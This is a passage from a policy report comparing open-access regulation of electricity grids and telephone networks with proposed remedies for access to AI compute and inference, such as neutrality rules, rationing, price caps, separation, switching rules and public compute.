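The loop was also convenient to lease. Each one served a particular customer, so leasing it to a competitor took no capacity from anyone else, and regulators could easily count loops and compare their prices. A competitor that connected its own equipment controlled the quality of its service, whereas bitstream customers depended on BT for quality and had slower connections.

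Regulators also had the power to examine the incumbents' costs. Separate accounts for the network were the most widely adopted of the five European measures in the early years. Openreach's separation made it easier to see how BT treated its own retail business. Setting a price could still take years, but the delay mattered less because the wires would last for decades.

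## Open access in electricity grids

A high-voltage line, unlike a local telephone loop, carries many companies' power at once, and it can carry only so much before it overheats or the grid becomes unstable. When American regulators opened these lines to competitors, they also had to decide who would go without when a line was full. A court would have to make the same kind of decision if it ordered a cloud company to share scarce accelerators.

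### From single orders to a standard tariff

After the Supreme Court ruled against Otter Tail's refusal to carry power for neighbouring towns, a town or generator in the same position usually still had to sue. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 offered a quicker route by letting wholesale buyers and sellers ask the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the successor to the Federal Power Commission, to order a utility to carry their power. But each applicant needed its own order, and FERC could not require delivery to households or other final customers.

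In 1996 FERC replaced this case-by-case approach with a general rule, *Promoting Wholesale Competition Through Open Access Non-discriminatory Transmission Services by Public Utilities*, better known as Order 888. Every utility under FERC's authority that ran interstate transmission lines had to file a standard tariff, a public document of prices and terms, and offer competitors service comparable to its own. The utility also had to price power, transmission and support services separately, and use the same tariff for its own new wholesale deals.

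FERC let utilities keep both power stations and transmission lines but required functional separation, meaning that the staff who operated the lines had to work separately from the staff who sold power. Many municipal and cooperative utilities were outside FERC's authority, so FERC required any of them that used another utility's open-access tariff to offer comparable service in return. According to FindLaw, five had filed such tariffs by the time FERC reheard the rule in 1997, and 20 had asked for exemptions.

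Established customers kept advantages over newcomers. A utility could reserve capacity for its established customers, including for growth in their demand that it reasonably forecast. A transmission customer with an expiring contract of a year or more could keep its place by matching a newcomer's offer. Utilities could also charge departing wholesale customers for power stations built to serve them. These concessions protected past investment but left newcomers only the remaining capacity.

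A companion rule, FERC's *Open Access Same-Time Information System* (1996), or Order 889, required utilities to post their spare capacity on a public electronic system. A utility's sales staff had to rely on the same postings as its competitors. The posted figure came from a calculation:

available capacity = what the line can carry − existing commitments − safety margins

Suppose a line can carry 1,000 MW, existing customers have reserved 750 MW, and the utility keeps a margin of 150 MW for breakdowns and forecasting errors. It posts the remaining 100 MW as available. If it raises the margin to 250 MW, it has nothing left to post, and a rival that wanted 50 MW cannot easily tell whether the utility is being cautious or protecting its own power stations from competition.

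Utilities chose their own methods for calculating spare transmission capacity until 2007, when FERC's Order 890 required more consistent methods and made utilities share their data and plan new lines openly. Order 890 also created a service that is firm except in specified hours or conditions, so that a newcomer could use a line that was full for only part of the year. A cloud company that turns a competitor away for lack of capacity makes much the same calculation, with allowances for failures and its own future needs, but no regulator prescribes its method.

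### Independent operators and separate owners

Under functional separation, the people who ran the lines still worked for a company that profited when rivals' power did not get through. In Order 2000, issued in December 1999, FERC encouraged utilities to hand control of their lines to regional transmission organisations. These bodies had to be independent of everyone who sold power, cover a large region and take responsibility for short-term reliability. The utilities still owned the lines and earned a regulated return on them.

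Utilities could choose whether to join an independent grid operator. These operators now run the grids that serve about two-thirds of American electricity demand, and the largest, PJM, covers all or part of 13 states. In most of the Southeast and much of the West, utilities still run their own lines under Order 888's tariff.

The European Union went further in its 2009 energy package, which generally bars companies that produce or sell power from controlling a transmission grid. Governments could let existing integrated companies keep their grids if an independent body or a closely supervised subsidiary ran them. France chose a subsidiary for EDF's grid. In Germany, E.ON sold its grid to the Dutch operator TenneT after promising a sale to settle a European Commission competition case.

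| Arrangement | Who owns the lines | Who operates them | Remaining reason to hinder rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional separation | A utility with power stations | Separate staff at the same utility | Strong, so regulators must watch daily decisions |
| Independent operator | A utility with power stations | A body that sells no power | The owner may delay new lines that would let in cheaper power |
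| Ownership separation | A company with no power stations | The same company | None from selling power |

The delay in the second row is a practical concern. The Commission's 2007 inquiry into the energy sector found that integrated German grid companies had spent only a small part of the money they earned from crowded cross-border lines on new connections. Selling the grid removes the motive to delay, but separate companies then have to plan the power stations and the lines.

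### Sharing a full line

Under Order 888's tariff, operators rationed crowded lines by type of contract. Customers with firm service paid for priority, and those with non-firm service used what was left. Suppose firm customers use 80 MW of a 100 MW line, non-firm customers use 20 MW, and a fault cuts the line to 60 MW. The non-firm customers lose all their service, and the firm customers each lose a quarter of theirs. The operator cuts non-firm customers first even if one of them would pay far more than a firm customer to stay connected.

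Most independent operators instead let prices decide. Take two zones joined by a 100 MW line. Western power stations can produce plenty of power at $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh), and eastern ones produce it at $50. Eastern customers need 500 MW, so the line fills with western power and eastern stations supply the other 400 MW. The price in each zone is the cost of supplying one more unit there, which is $20 in the west and $50 in the east. In one hour the money moves as follows:

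| Payment | Quantity | Price | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern customers pay | 500 MWh | $50 | $25,000 |
| Eastern power stations receive | 400 MWh | $50 | $20,000 |
| Western power stations receive for exports | 100 MWh | $20 | $2,000 |
| Left over | 100 MWh | $30 | $3,000 |

The operator pays the $3,000 it collects, known as congestion revenue, to holders of financial transmission rights. A right to 100 MW from west to east pays its holder 100 times the difference between the two prices. An eastern supplier that buys 100 MW in the west at $20 per MWh pays the operator $30 per MWh for delivery and gets $30 back from its right, so its power costs $20. If the eastern price jumps to $80, the delivery charge and the payment from the right both rise to $60. When the line has spare capacity and the prices are equal, the right pays nothing. If the west becomes more expensive than the east,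 the holder usually has to pay.

Operators give many of these rights, or the proceeds of auctioning them, to the suppliers whose customers pay for the grid. Traders can also buy rights. California's market monitor has criticised such auctions because the rights sold for much less than they later paid out, at the expense of ordinary customers.

A financial right does not let its holder keep others off the line. An eastern power station owner with a physical right to all 100 MW could leave the line idle and force customers to buy from its own station. Financial rights prevent this, but *Transmission Rights and Market Power on Electric Power Networks* (Joskow and Tirole, 2000) shows that an eastern generator that holds them has more reason to push up the local price. A $10/MWh increase would earn it another $1,000 an hour on its 100 MW of rights.

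The price difference is also the value of expanding the line, since another megawatt would save $30 in every such hour. A line of more than 500 MW would bring the eastern price down to $20 and cut eastern customers' bill from $25,000 to $10,000, but it would also eliminate the congestion revenue. A line owner that kept this revenue would therefore have a reason not to build. American line owners mostly earn a regulated return instead. Compute owners keep the gains from scarcity, as they did when B200 rents roughly quadrupled in 2026, though each knows that a competitor may build if it doesn't.

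### Evidence from restructured markets

*Market Organization and Efficiency in Electricity Markets* (Mansur and White, 2012) studies PJM's westward expansion in October 2004. Before then, companies in PJM and the new area traded with each other through private deals. Afterwards, PJM's daily auction chose the cheapest combination of offers that the lines could carry. The gain was about $160 million a year, against a one-off cost of about $40 million. The change was so quick that the power stations and lines stayed almost the same, so the estimate isolates the benefit of allocating existing capacity better.

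Cicala's *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation* (2022) compared regions that adopted such markets at different times between 1999 and 2012. Production costs fell by about 5%, trade between areas rose by 25%, and the cost of running uneconomical power stations fell by 16%.

Restructuring also led independent companies to buy almost half of the country's 103 nuclear reactors from regulated utilities. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% increase in the reactors' operating performance, mainly because the reactors shut down less often and for less time. The extra output was worth about $2.5 billion a year. An independent owner keeps the profit from each additional hour of operation, whereas a regulated utility would have to pass much of it on to customers.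 But a few companies bought many of the reactors, so the gain may come partly from their experience of running a large fleet. Open access contributed indirectly, since an independent reactor is worth little if the local utility can refuse to carry its power.

These gains were much less noticeable to consumers than the reformers had promised. In *The US Electricity Industry After 20 Years of Restructuring* (2015), Borenstein and Bushnell concluded that generation had become significantly more efficient, but that changes in gas prices and technology had affected electricity bills more than restructuring had. In their view, the main political motive for restructuring was to escape paying for expensive old power stations. Large customers wanted to buy at market prices when these were below regulated prices, and became less enthusiastic when gas became expensive.

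### The California crisis

California opened its market in 1998. Its three large utilities sold most of their gas-fired power stations and bought much of their power in daily and hourly markets, while the state froze most retail prices. In 2000, dry weather reduced hydroelectric power, gas prices rose and demand grew. The utilities had to pay far more for power than they could charge for it. Rolling blackouts followed in early 2001, and the largest utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, filed for bankruptcy that April.

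Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, compared actual prices with those a fully competitive market would have produced. Spending on wholesale power rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. They attributed 21% of the increase to higher production costs, 20% to the extra profit that cheaper power stations would earn even in a competitive market, and 59%, or about $4.1 billion, to market power.

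None of the sellers needed a large market share. Suppose customers want 980 MW and power stations can produce 1,000 MW in total. A company with 50 MW has only 5% of the capacity, but without it the others can supply just 950 MW, so buyers must accept its price or go short. This company would fall below competition law's usual thresholds for dominance. The same could happen in cloud computing in a severe shortage, though a start-up can postpone a project more easily than a city can go without electricity.

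Some traders also exploited the congestion rules. Enron's internal memos described a scheme that collected payments for relieving crowded lines without moving any power. Prices fell in mid-2001 after FERC limited them across the western states, but lower gas prices, conservation and new power stations helped too.

### Connecting data centres

Order 888 helped sellers of power reach buyers, but the newest dispute is about very large buyers that want more power than the grid can deliver. PJM forecast in 2025 that its peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres responsible for 30 GW. In a December 2025 order about data centres built beside power stations, FERC found that the lack of clear and consistent terms in PJM's tariff had led to unequal treatment, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders PJM to Establish Terms and Conditions in Its Tariff* (2025).

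On 18 June 2026 FERC told the six regional operators under its authority to justify their rules for other large customers or change them. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) suggests that separate orders expose the reforms to less litigation than a single national rule. White & Case notes that FERC left open the possibility of rules for regions without a regional operator.

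In FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM, the commissioners suggested counting a new site as a large load if it needs at least 50 MW and connects at more than 69 kilovolts. They wanted PJM to explain why its tariff did not:

- require a study of each request within 60 to 90 days
- charge a non-refundable fee and demand growing commitments, to discourage speculative requests and duplicates of the same project
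- recover a minimum payment towards new lines even if the data centre never opens
- offer other types of service to customers willing to cut their consumption when the grid is short

The commissioners placed most of these duties on the utility or supplier that obtains transmission for the data centre, because states regulate retail sales. PJM had proposed that, from June 2027, new data centres of 50 MW or more that did not bring new generating capacity would be the first to lose power in a shortage. In October, FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

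PJM's underlying problem is a shortage of power stations. PJM holds auctions that pay generators to be available in a future year. Gayed (2026), in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*, reports that the 2028/29 auction bought 138,318 MW, 6,831 MW less than needed, at a capped price of $325 per megawatt per day. A simulation without the cap produced a price of $554.72. The cap saved customers billions of dollars but weakened the incentive to build, and only 525 MW of the capacity bought was new.

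All six operators filed proposals in November. Four of them would cut off data centres with non-firm service once the market price reached a set level, according to Gayed (2026), in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*:

| Operator | Price at which non-firm data centres lose power |
|---|---|
| Southwest Power Pool | $25 per MWh |
| MISO, mainly in the Midwest | $100 per MWh |
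| New York | $200 per MWh |
| New England | $250 per MWh |

These prices are far below what the power is worth to a data centre. One megawatt runs about 480 GB300 chips. Rented at $10 an hour each, they bring in $4,800 per MWh, 19 times New England's limit. In an ordinary auction, data centres would outbid almost everyone, but the proposals put other customers first and let data centres connect sooner in return. An operator can often postpone training until the power returns, but it needs spare machines elsewhere to keep inference running.

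PJM would require customers of its new flexible services to cut consumption within five minutes. It would suspend a customer for 120 days after a first failure and end that customer's service after a second. PJM also proposed to study new power stations and large customers together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Gayed describes this as about twice as fast as the current process, but a year is four times the longest study period FERC had suggested. Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues that the combined queue would delay both power stations and customers. He works for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, whose members want to connect quickly.

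Queues are a poor measure of real demand because companies can ask for more connections than they will use. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that a separate emergency purchase of generating capacity planned by PJM could shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW after utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers. MISO would charge $250,000 to apply. That fee is trivial for a 50 MW data centre, whose chips and servers might cost $1.2 billion, so having to pay for grid upgrades even if the site is never built should deter speculation much more.

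Stronger financial commitments also favour companies with the best credit. In October Google signed a 20-year contract for 890 MW of additional nuclear output from Constellation, which will invest more than $4.3 billion to produce it. A neocloud that borrows against five-year leases would struggle to offer a generator the same security.

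## Access remedies designed for AI inference

FERC opened the American grid through a mix of equal-treatment requirements, rules for when lines were full, regulated charges and independent operators. Proposals for AI inference draw on all of these and add publicly owned machines and easier switching between clouds. Some of these proposals would stop a provider from favouring its own products, but few would help a start-up that cannot find eight accelerators to rent.

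### Equal treatment

Besanson and Celani's proposal, Neutral Inference, would leave ownership unchanged but forbid a provider that has become a gatekeeper from favoring its own products over competing ones that run on its service. Their February 2026 paper sets out three duties, and Besanson added one on restricted tiers in April.

| Duty | What the provider must do | How an auditor would check |
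|---|---|---|
| Equal quality of service | Give competitors' requests materially the same speed, reliability and limits as its own products, after allowing for real differences in cost and risk | Send paired test requests and compare published statistics |
| Auditable routing | Log which tools an assistant could have chosen, which it chose, and whether a commercial relationship influenced the choice | Compare the choices with independent measures of quality |
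| Non-discriminatory terms | Offer similar buyers similar terms, and not punish those that also use other providers | Compare contracts and settle disputes quickly |
| Openness about restricted tiers | Publish why it restricts a model, who qualifies and what would lead to wider release | Review the list of partners and the release conditions |

The most developed part of Besanson and Celani's proposal is the audit of service quality, which compares identical requests sent through the provider's app and its public API. If, over seven days, 95% of responses arrive within 4 seconds in the app and within 4.8 seconds through the API, the gap is 20%. That exceeds the 15% they allow, so the auditor flags it unless the provider has documented an objective reason. A regulator could then order interim measures and impose penalties tied to the provider's revenue from inference.

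A fixed percentage threshold misses some harm. A provider could hold the gap at 14% for years, so a task that takes an agent ten minutes on the provider's own service would take more than eleven on a competitor's. A slowdown that lasts three days around a product launch might end before it counts as sustained. The threshold can also raise false alarms. If a provider refuses 10 of 10,000 requests from its app and 12 of 10,000 from the API, the gap is 20%, but chance could easily produce it. The auditor would need a minimum absolute difference as well as a percentage.

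Besanson defends some tolerance because he thinks perfect equality would weaken a provider's reason to invest. He suggests a band of 10% to 15%, which he presents as a judgement, not a result of his model.

Neutral Inference would bind only designated providers. Besanson proposes four tests for designation: heavy reliance by customers, competition with those customers, high switching costs, and either a measured quality gap or an unexplained restricted tier. He concludes that Google and OpenAI meet all four, that Microsoft and Anthropic's coding business need monitoring, and that Anthropic's consumer business falls outside the rules. But the designation of Google and OpenAI rests on the model figures that do not fit his own formula. His central estimate of the harm from discrimination, $66 billion a year, is no more reliable. Its largest item is $45 billion for Google, but his stated inputs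 of more than five billion users and a loss of about $12 each would give at least $60 billion.

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) contains a draft federal statute, modelled on the Communications Act of 1934, that would cover every company offering a foundation model (a large model that others can adapt to many uses), without requiring designation. It would ban unjust or unreasonable discrimination between similarly situated customers in price, speed, rate limits, uptime and access to new versions. The provider's own apps and the firms it has invested in would count as customers, so the ban would also cover unfair favouritism towards them. For example, OpenAI's start-up fund has invested in Harvey, a legal tool that uses OpenAI's models and competes with other legal tools that may use them too. Providers could still charge more for faster service, as long as the tiers were not a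 disguise for discrimination.

Ramzanali and Rajan write that their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, but that depends on what "similarly situated" means. Anthropic could argue that a tool about to join OpenAI is not similarly situated to an independent one. If a regulator accepted this argument, the rule would fail in the case that inspired it. If the regulator rejected it, developers would have to sell their best models to their closest competitors. The rule would also need to cover a customer's own customers, since Anthropic reportedly restricted xAI's use of Claude through Cursor in January 2026 while continuing to supply Cursor.

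A statute that applies to everyone avoids long arguments about market power. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that gave Anthropic 40% of spending on model APIs in late 2025, ahead of OpenAI (27%) and Google (21%). Even Anthropic's share would be too low for most American monopolisation cases and borderline in Europe. But the statute would also bind developers too small to harm anyone.

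Opponents of such rules argue that the threat of a better model already constrains the market leader. OpenAI's share of this market has fallen from half at the end of 2023, which supports their argument. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of short monopolies can still do lasting damage, because a few months' lead may be enough to capture customers.

In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026), Ramzanali and Wheeler make a similar proposal. Wheeler chaired the FCC when it adopted its 2015 net neutrality rules. Besanson and Celani expect American courts to resist imposing broad access duties, and Ramzanali and Rajan expect an FTC rule to lead to litigation. The proposal would therefore probably need legislation from Congress.

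### Sharing capacity when there is not enough

Equal treatment does not create machines. Suppose that a cloud company has 100 units of capacity and three customers want 150 between them. A large developer, A, wants 75 and would pay $10 an hour for each. A software company, B, wants 45 at $7, and a start-up, C, wants 30 at $5. A duty to share in proportion to demand gives each of them two thirds of what it asked for. Other rules divide the same 100 units differently:

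| Rule | A receives | B receives | C receives | Hourly value at the buyers' own bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal proportions | 50 | 30 | 20 | $810 |
| Queue, if C applied first and A last | 25 | 45 | 30 | $715 |
| Auction | 75 | 25 | 0 | $925 |
| Auction with a limit of 50 per buyer | 50 | 45 | 5 | $840 |

Fifty units of demand go unmet under every rule. Proportional sharing also rewards exaggeration. If B asks for 90 units while the others tell the truth, it receives 46, slightly more than it needs, and C's share falls from 20 to 15. Once everyone exaggerates, the requests no longer reflect real demand.

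A published queue helps a regulator catch favouritism by comparing the date of each request with the date of delivery. The queue would need deposits to deter speculative requests, as electricity grid connection queues do. The owner could still make fewer machines available by claiming that it needs more in reserve.

A use-it-or-lose-it rule can increase output. If tenants have reserved all 100 units but run only 88, releasing the other 12 lets somebody else use them. But use is hard to define. A tenant can keep chips busy with pointless calculations to avoid losing them, and a company that serves people in one region may need 100 units at midday and 40 at night. It would be better to make that company offer its idle hours to others, with the right to take the machines back at short notice, than to cancel its lease. This arrangement suits overnight document processing but not a start-up whose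 customers expect answers all day.

A basic remedy would be to forbid contract terms that ban subletting, so that tenants could resell capacity they no longer need without waiting for a regulator. Owners could reasonably object that they would no longer choose who uses their machines and could unknowingly break export rules. The original tenant would therefore have to check the new one.

Auctions allocate machines to the highest bidders and show how much more capacity is worth building. They also shut out the start-up in the example, whose customers may value its work but have not yet paid for it. A limit on how much each buyer can purchase helps B more than C.

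*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali 2025), the most detailed American plan for the cloud market, relies on bans more than on allocation rules. It would forbid cloud companies to give preferred customers priority when supply is limited. The later statute on AI models contains a similar ban on giving priority to a provider's affiliates. Neither sets a rule for which customers should go without capacity. Ramzanali would also ban discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount, which might make it harder for neoclouds to win the long contracts they borrow against.

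Ramzanali also suggests designating cloud computing as critical infrastructure. The government could then use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to allocate cloud capacity for defence. During a shortage, a military order would push every commercial customer further back in the queue.

### Regulated prices

A regulator could cap the hourly price of renting an accelerator, as state commissions capped the price of leasing telephone loops under TELRIC. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) include rate regulation among their tools for AI. Besanson advises against cost-based prices, which he expects to reduce innovation.

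The cap would have to cover the hardware, electricity, buildings, staff and a reasonable return. The hardware part depends heavily on how long the chip remains useful. For an accelerator that costs $50,000 with its share of the server, and a return of 10% a year, the same formula as for the loops gives:

| Assumed working life | Hardware cost per hour |
|---|---|
| 5 years | $1.51 |
| 4 years | $1.80 |
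| 3 years | $2.30 |
| 2 years | $3.29 |

Cutting a chip's assumed life from four years to two raises this cost by 83%. For the telephone loop, cutting it from 20 years to 10 raised the equivalent cost by only 39%. A disagreement of a year or two over asset life hardly mattered for copper wire, but it would be the main issue in a pricing case for chips.

Chips also lose value unevenly. Suppose the cost of buying the same computing power falls by 30% a year and the accelerator works for three years. To recover its money, the owner needs about $3.08 an hour in the first year, $2.15 in the second and $1.51 in the third. If the regulator starts at the flat price of $2.30 and then cuts it by 30% a year to match newer chips, the owner recovers only about $37,000 of its $50,000 in today's money. An investor who expected this would not buy the chip. A pricing case as slow as those for telephone lines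 could also take up most of the chip's working life.

Rents in 2026 did not fall as such a schedule assumes. A cap of $4 an hour on the B200, enough to cover hardware and running costs, would have been less than half the late-November market rent of $9.52. Demand would have far exceeded supply, so the regulator would still have needed a rationing rule. A tenant with 1,000 chips could have sublet them for a profit of about $48 million a year, unless the regulator also banned resale. The cap would not have lowered memory prices, because the owner's costs include whatever SK Hynix and Nvidia charge.

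Ramzanali and Rajan would require only model providers to publish their prices, including discounts. Extending the requirement to accelerators would help small buyers, who often do not know what others pay. But it would also let sellers see one another's prices, which makes it easier for a few large firms to keep prices high without an agreement. Publishing averages after a delay would reduce that risk.

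### Separating clouds from model businesses

A cloud company that sells no AI products has no reason to hold back customers that do. This is the rationale for structural separation, which Narechania and Sitaraman put first among their regulatory tools, followed by non-discrimination and open-access duties and interoperability rules. They favour rules set in advance and regard competition from open-source AI as a "false promise".

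Ramzanali proposes separating rented computing infrastructure, and the tools for building software on it, from the AI models, applications and finished software that depend on them. No company could own businesses on both sides, and the separated companies could not share staff or directors. An agency would classify the hundreds of products each cloud provider sells, but the duty to separate would take effect without waiting for its decisions. Ramzanali cites precedents such as a 1906 law that separated railways from coal mines. He also argues that shareholders need not lose, because they would exchange one asset for another and investors often value unrelated businesses more highly when they are separate.

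Separation is easier to verify than equal treatment because ownership is on record and regulators don't have to measure latency. But a long contract can let the cloud business keep favoring its former affiliate. If Google's cloud became independent and then leased most of its TPUs to the separate Gemini business for five years, other developers would be little better off. Separation would probably need an equal-treatment rule during the first years.

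The plan could also reduce the supply of compute for rent, because it applies to cloud companies of every size but exempts companies that use their machines only for themselves, such as Meta. SpaceX makes Grok and rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic, so it would have to sell one of the two businesses or stop renting to outsiders. If it stopped renting, the market would lose about 300,000 H100 equivalents.

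Besanson would keep separation as a last resort because it would lose the savings from running models and machines together. Supporters of separation accept that loss to remove a conflict of interest that audits might miss. The two sides disagree partly about how large the savings are, and outsiders have little evidence because the companies do not publish the figures.

In March 2026 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, the research centre that Sitaraman directs, proposed a "Glass-Steagall for AI" in a paper on what Congress should do after a crash in AI investment, according to its *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. The name refers to the law Congress passed in 1933, after a crash, to separate ordinary banking from dealing in securities. Falling share prices would weaken the companies' resistance, but a forced sale would also raise less money.

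### AI as a public utility

Separation, equal treatment and price regulation all come from the law of public utilities, and Sitaraman argued in October 2026 that this law reaches well beyond water and electricity. It has covered railways, banks, grain elevators, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths. He identifies public utilities by family resemblance, so an industry need not have every typical feature. Public utilities usually supply something that many other activities need, and they usually sell a service, which customers cannot store and trade like goods. Competition also works badly in these industries, for example because one firm can serve everyone most cheaply, the service becomes more valuable as more people use it, or customers cannot easily leave.

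By this test, rented compute is more like a utility than the chips themselves are, because a buyer can resell a chip. The resemblance is weakest on natural monopoly, since thousands of servers can each run a large model efficiently. It is stronger on switching costs, which are high at least for customers who have built a product around one provider. The test is much easier to meet than the law of essential facilities, because it doesn't require a single firm to control an indispensable input.

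Sitaraman lists goals beyond fair prices, including reliable service, universal access and limits on the political power of the very rich. These goals can conflict. Utility law has also tried to prevent "destructive competition", which can mean protecting established companies from newcomers. Sitaraman acknowledges that some critics see the whole field as regulatory capture, in which the rules benefit the regulated companies. Otter Tail's local monopolies, for example, came from public franchises. A regulator that required today's largest clouds to serve everyone in return for secure profits might entrench them in the same way.

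### Easier switching between clouds

Governments have gone furthest with rules that help customers leave a cloud provider. These rules mostly target egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out, and technical features that work on only one cloud.

| Law or inquiry | Latest stage | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act | In application since 12 September 2025 | Ban on charges for switching from 12 January 2027 |
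| EU Digital Markets Act | Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds designated on 8 December 2026 | Compliance within six months; a wider cloud investigation is still open |
| UK cloud inquiry | Voluntary commitments since March 2026, which the regulator found insufficient in October | A full investigation remains possible |

The Data Act lets a customer leave a cloud provider after at most two months' notice and normally complete the move within 30 days. Until January 2027, providers may charge no more than the move costs them. The Act does not count penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early as switching charges, and many customers rent accelerators on such contracts.

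The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on very large platforms that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. The Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026) names them as the first gatekeepers for cloud computing. A company normally qualifies by size, including 45 million monthly users in the EU. Cloud services had avoided designation because businesses buy them under contracts that make individual users hard to count, so the Commission had to investigate their position instead. It opened the investigations in November 2025 and told both companies in June 2026 that it thought they qualified, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026).

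Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, reports that the Commission found that proprietary features made it hard for customers to switch, and expected AI investment to strengthen this dependence. Amazon has about 28% of the world cloud market and Microsoft 21%, both below the 40% share at which European law usually begins to find dominance. Designation under the DMA therefore avoids the need to prove dominance, which would defeat most essential-facilities claims against a cloud company. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

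Amazon and Microsoft must let customers switch between software offered through their clouds and continuously move their data elsewhere. These duties could help a customer replace Microsoft's AI tool with a competitor's while staying on Azure. But Kirkwood notes that the drafters wrote few of the DMA's duties with clouds in mind. The requirement of fair terms of access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, so it does not oblige Amazon to rent accelerators to anyone. The Commission will decide in its third investigation whether the DMA suits clouds at all. Open Markets Institute Europe's *OMI Applauds EU Decision To Appoint Amazon and Microsoft As Cloud Gatekeepers* welcomes the designations.

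Britain has relied on voluntary commitments from cloud providers. The Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) *Cloud services market investigation* ended in July 2025 with a recommendation that the CMA use its digital markets powers to examine Amazon and Microsoft. In March 2026 the CMA accepted non-binding commitments from both on egress fees and compatibility, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation*. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* promised a review after six months. In The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*, Kip Meek, who chaired the inquiry, called this "perfectly sensible and pragmatic". Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud company, warned that voluntary commitments are difficult to enforce.

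On 15 October Amazon updated *Delivering good outcomes for UK customers* (2026), its own account of its improvements. The next day the CMA said that Amazon and Microsoft could both do more and that it might still open a full investigation, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). The CMA has moved faster on Microsoft's business software. Its *Proposed decision* (2026) would give Microsoft "strategic market status" in that area, which would allow the CMA to impose binding rules. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027.

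Switching rules probably matter less for inference than for ordinary cloud use. At an illustrative $0.09 per gigabyte, moving the 8-bit weights of Mistral Large 4 out of a cloud would cost about $100, and a customer can download them again instead. Moving a petabyte of company records would cost $90,000. Many inference customers stay with a provider for other reasons, such as software written for that provider's features or a fine-tuned model that the host will not hand over. Ramzanali's plan would address some of these by requiring clouds to support open standards and let customers take the data they provided or generated. Even perfect portability helps little if no other cloud has an available machine.

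### Public compute

A government can also buy computers and decide who may use them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* gives two examples, the American National AI Research Resource and the European EuroHPC programme, which pool publicly funded computing. Sitaraman and Karun Parek have studied government AI programmes in nine countries. Sitaraman's *Public Options* lists the trade-offs as state capacity, dependence on companies, competition, national security and equity.

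Public supercomputers are much smaller than private fleets. Germany's JUPITER, the largest in the EuroHPC network, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. Britain's Isambard-AI has about 5,400 GH200s.

| Fleet | Approximate size in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Google, end of 2025 | 5 million |
| Meta, end of 2025 | 2.3 million |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1 million or more |
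| Colossus 1 | 300,000 |
| JUPITER | 24,000 |
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 |

Google's fleet was about 200 times the size of JUPITER, which also runs climate models and other scientific simulations. In 2023 an American task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years for the National AI Research Resource, an amount Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in less than a month. The EU announced a larger effort in February 2025, a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If those chips were B200s, the four sites together would have roughly 900,000 H100 equivalents, close to what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

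Research programmes usually grant a fixed number of compute hours, which suits an academic who wants to test a model but not a company that has to answer customers every day. A public cloud for inference would need ongoing funding for permanent capacity, on-call staff and new chips every few years. Useful measures of its success would be how long applicants wait and how many of them have no other source of compute.

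During a shortage, a government that buys chips competes with the same start-ups it wants to help. Its orders add to supply only if they lead manufacturers to build more. Joel Dodge of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator has proposed using the Defense Production Act to obtain the hardware, which would secure machines for the public cloud by taking them from other buyers. The Accelerator's paper on an investment crash suggests turning abandoned data centres into a public cloud. That would avoid bidding against other buyers, though the chips inside might be several years old.

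Public ownership also leaves officials with the power to refuse access, and they may favour national champions or exclude critics. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* draws on Elinor Ostrom's research on fisheries and irrigation systems that their users run themselves. The systems that last have clear membership, rules that users can change, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that rise with repeated offences. A public cloud could adopt these features by giving researchers and small companies seats on the body that allocates computing time.

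### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Effect on prices | Effect on investment | Who can refuse service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Little direct effect | Slightly weaker reason for providers to build | The provider, if it treats similar customers alike |
| Sharing scarce capacity | None from proportional sharing; auctions may raise them | Weaker if owners must give up machines cheaply; stronger if they keep auction revenue | The rule decides who goes without |
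| Regulated prices | Lower for customers who get machines | Weaker, especially if the regulator overestimates a chip's useful life | The owner, unless it also has a duty to serve |
| Separation | Uncertain, since competition may grow but some savings disappear | Uncertain | The cloud company, with less reason to refuse AI developers |
| Easier switching | Lower where other clouds have spare machines | Little effect | Every owner, but customers can leave more easily |
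| Public compute | Lower for those who qualify; may raise chip prices for others | Adds capacity if manufacturers expand, otherwise displaces private buyers | Public officials |

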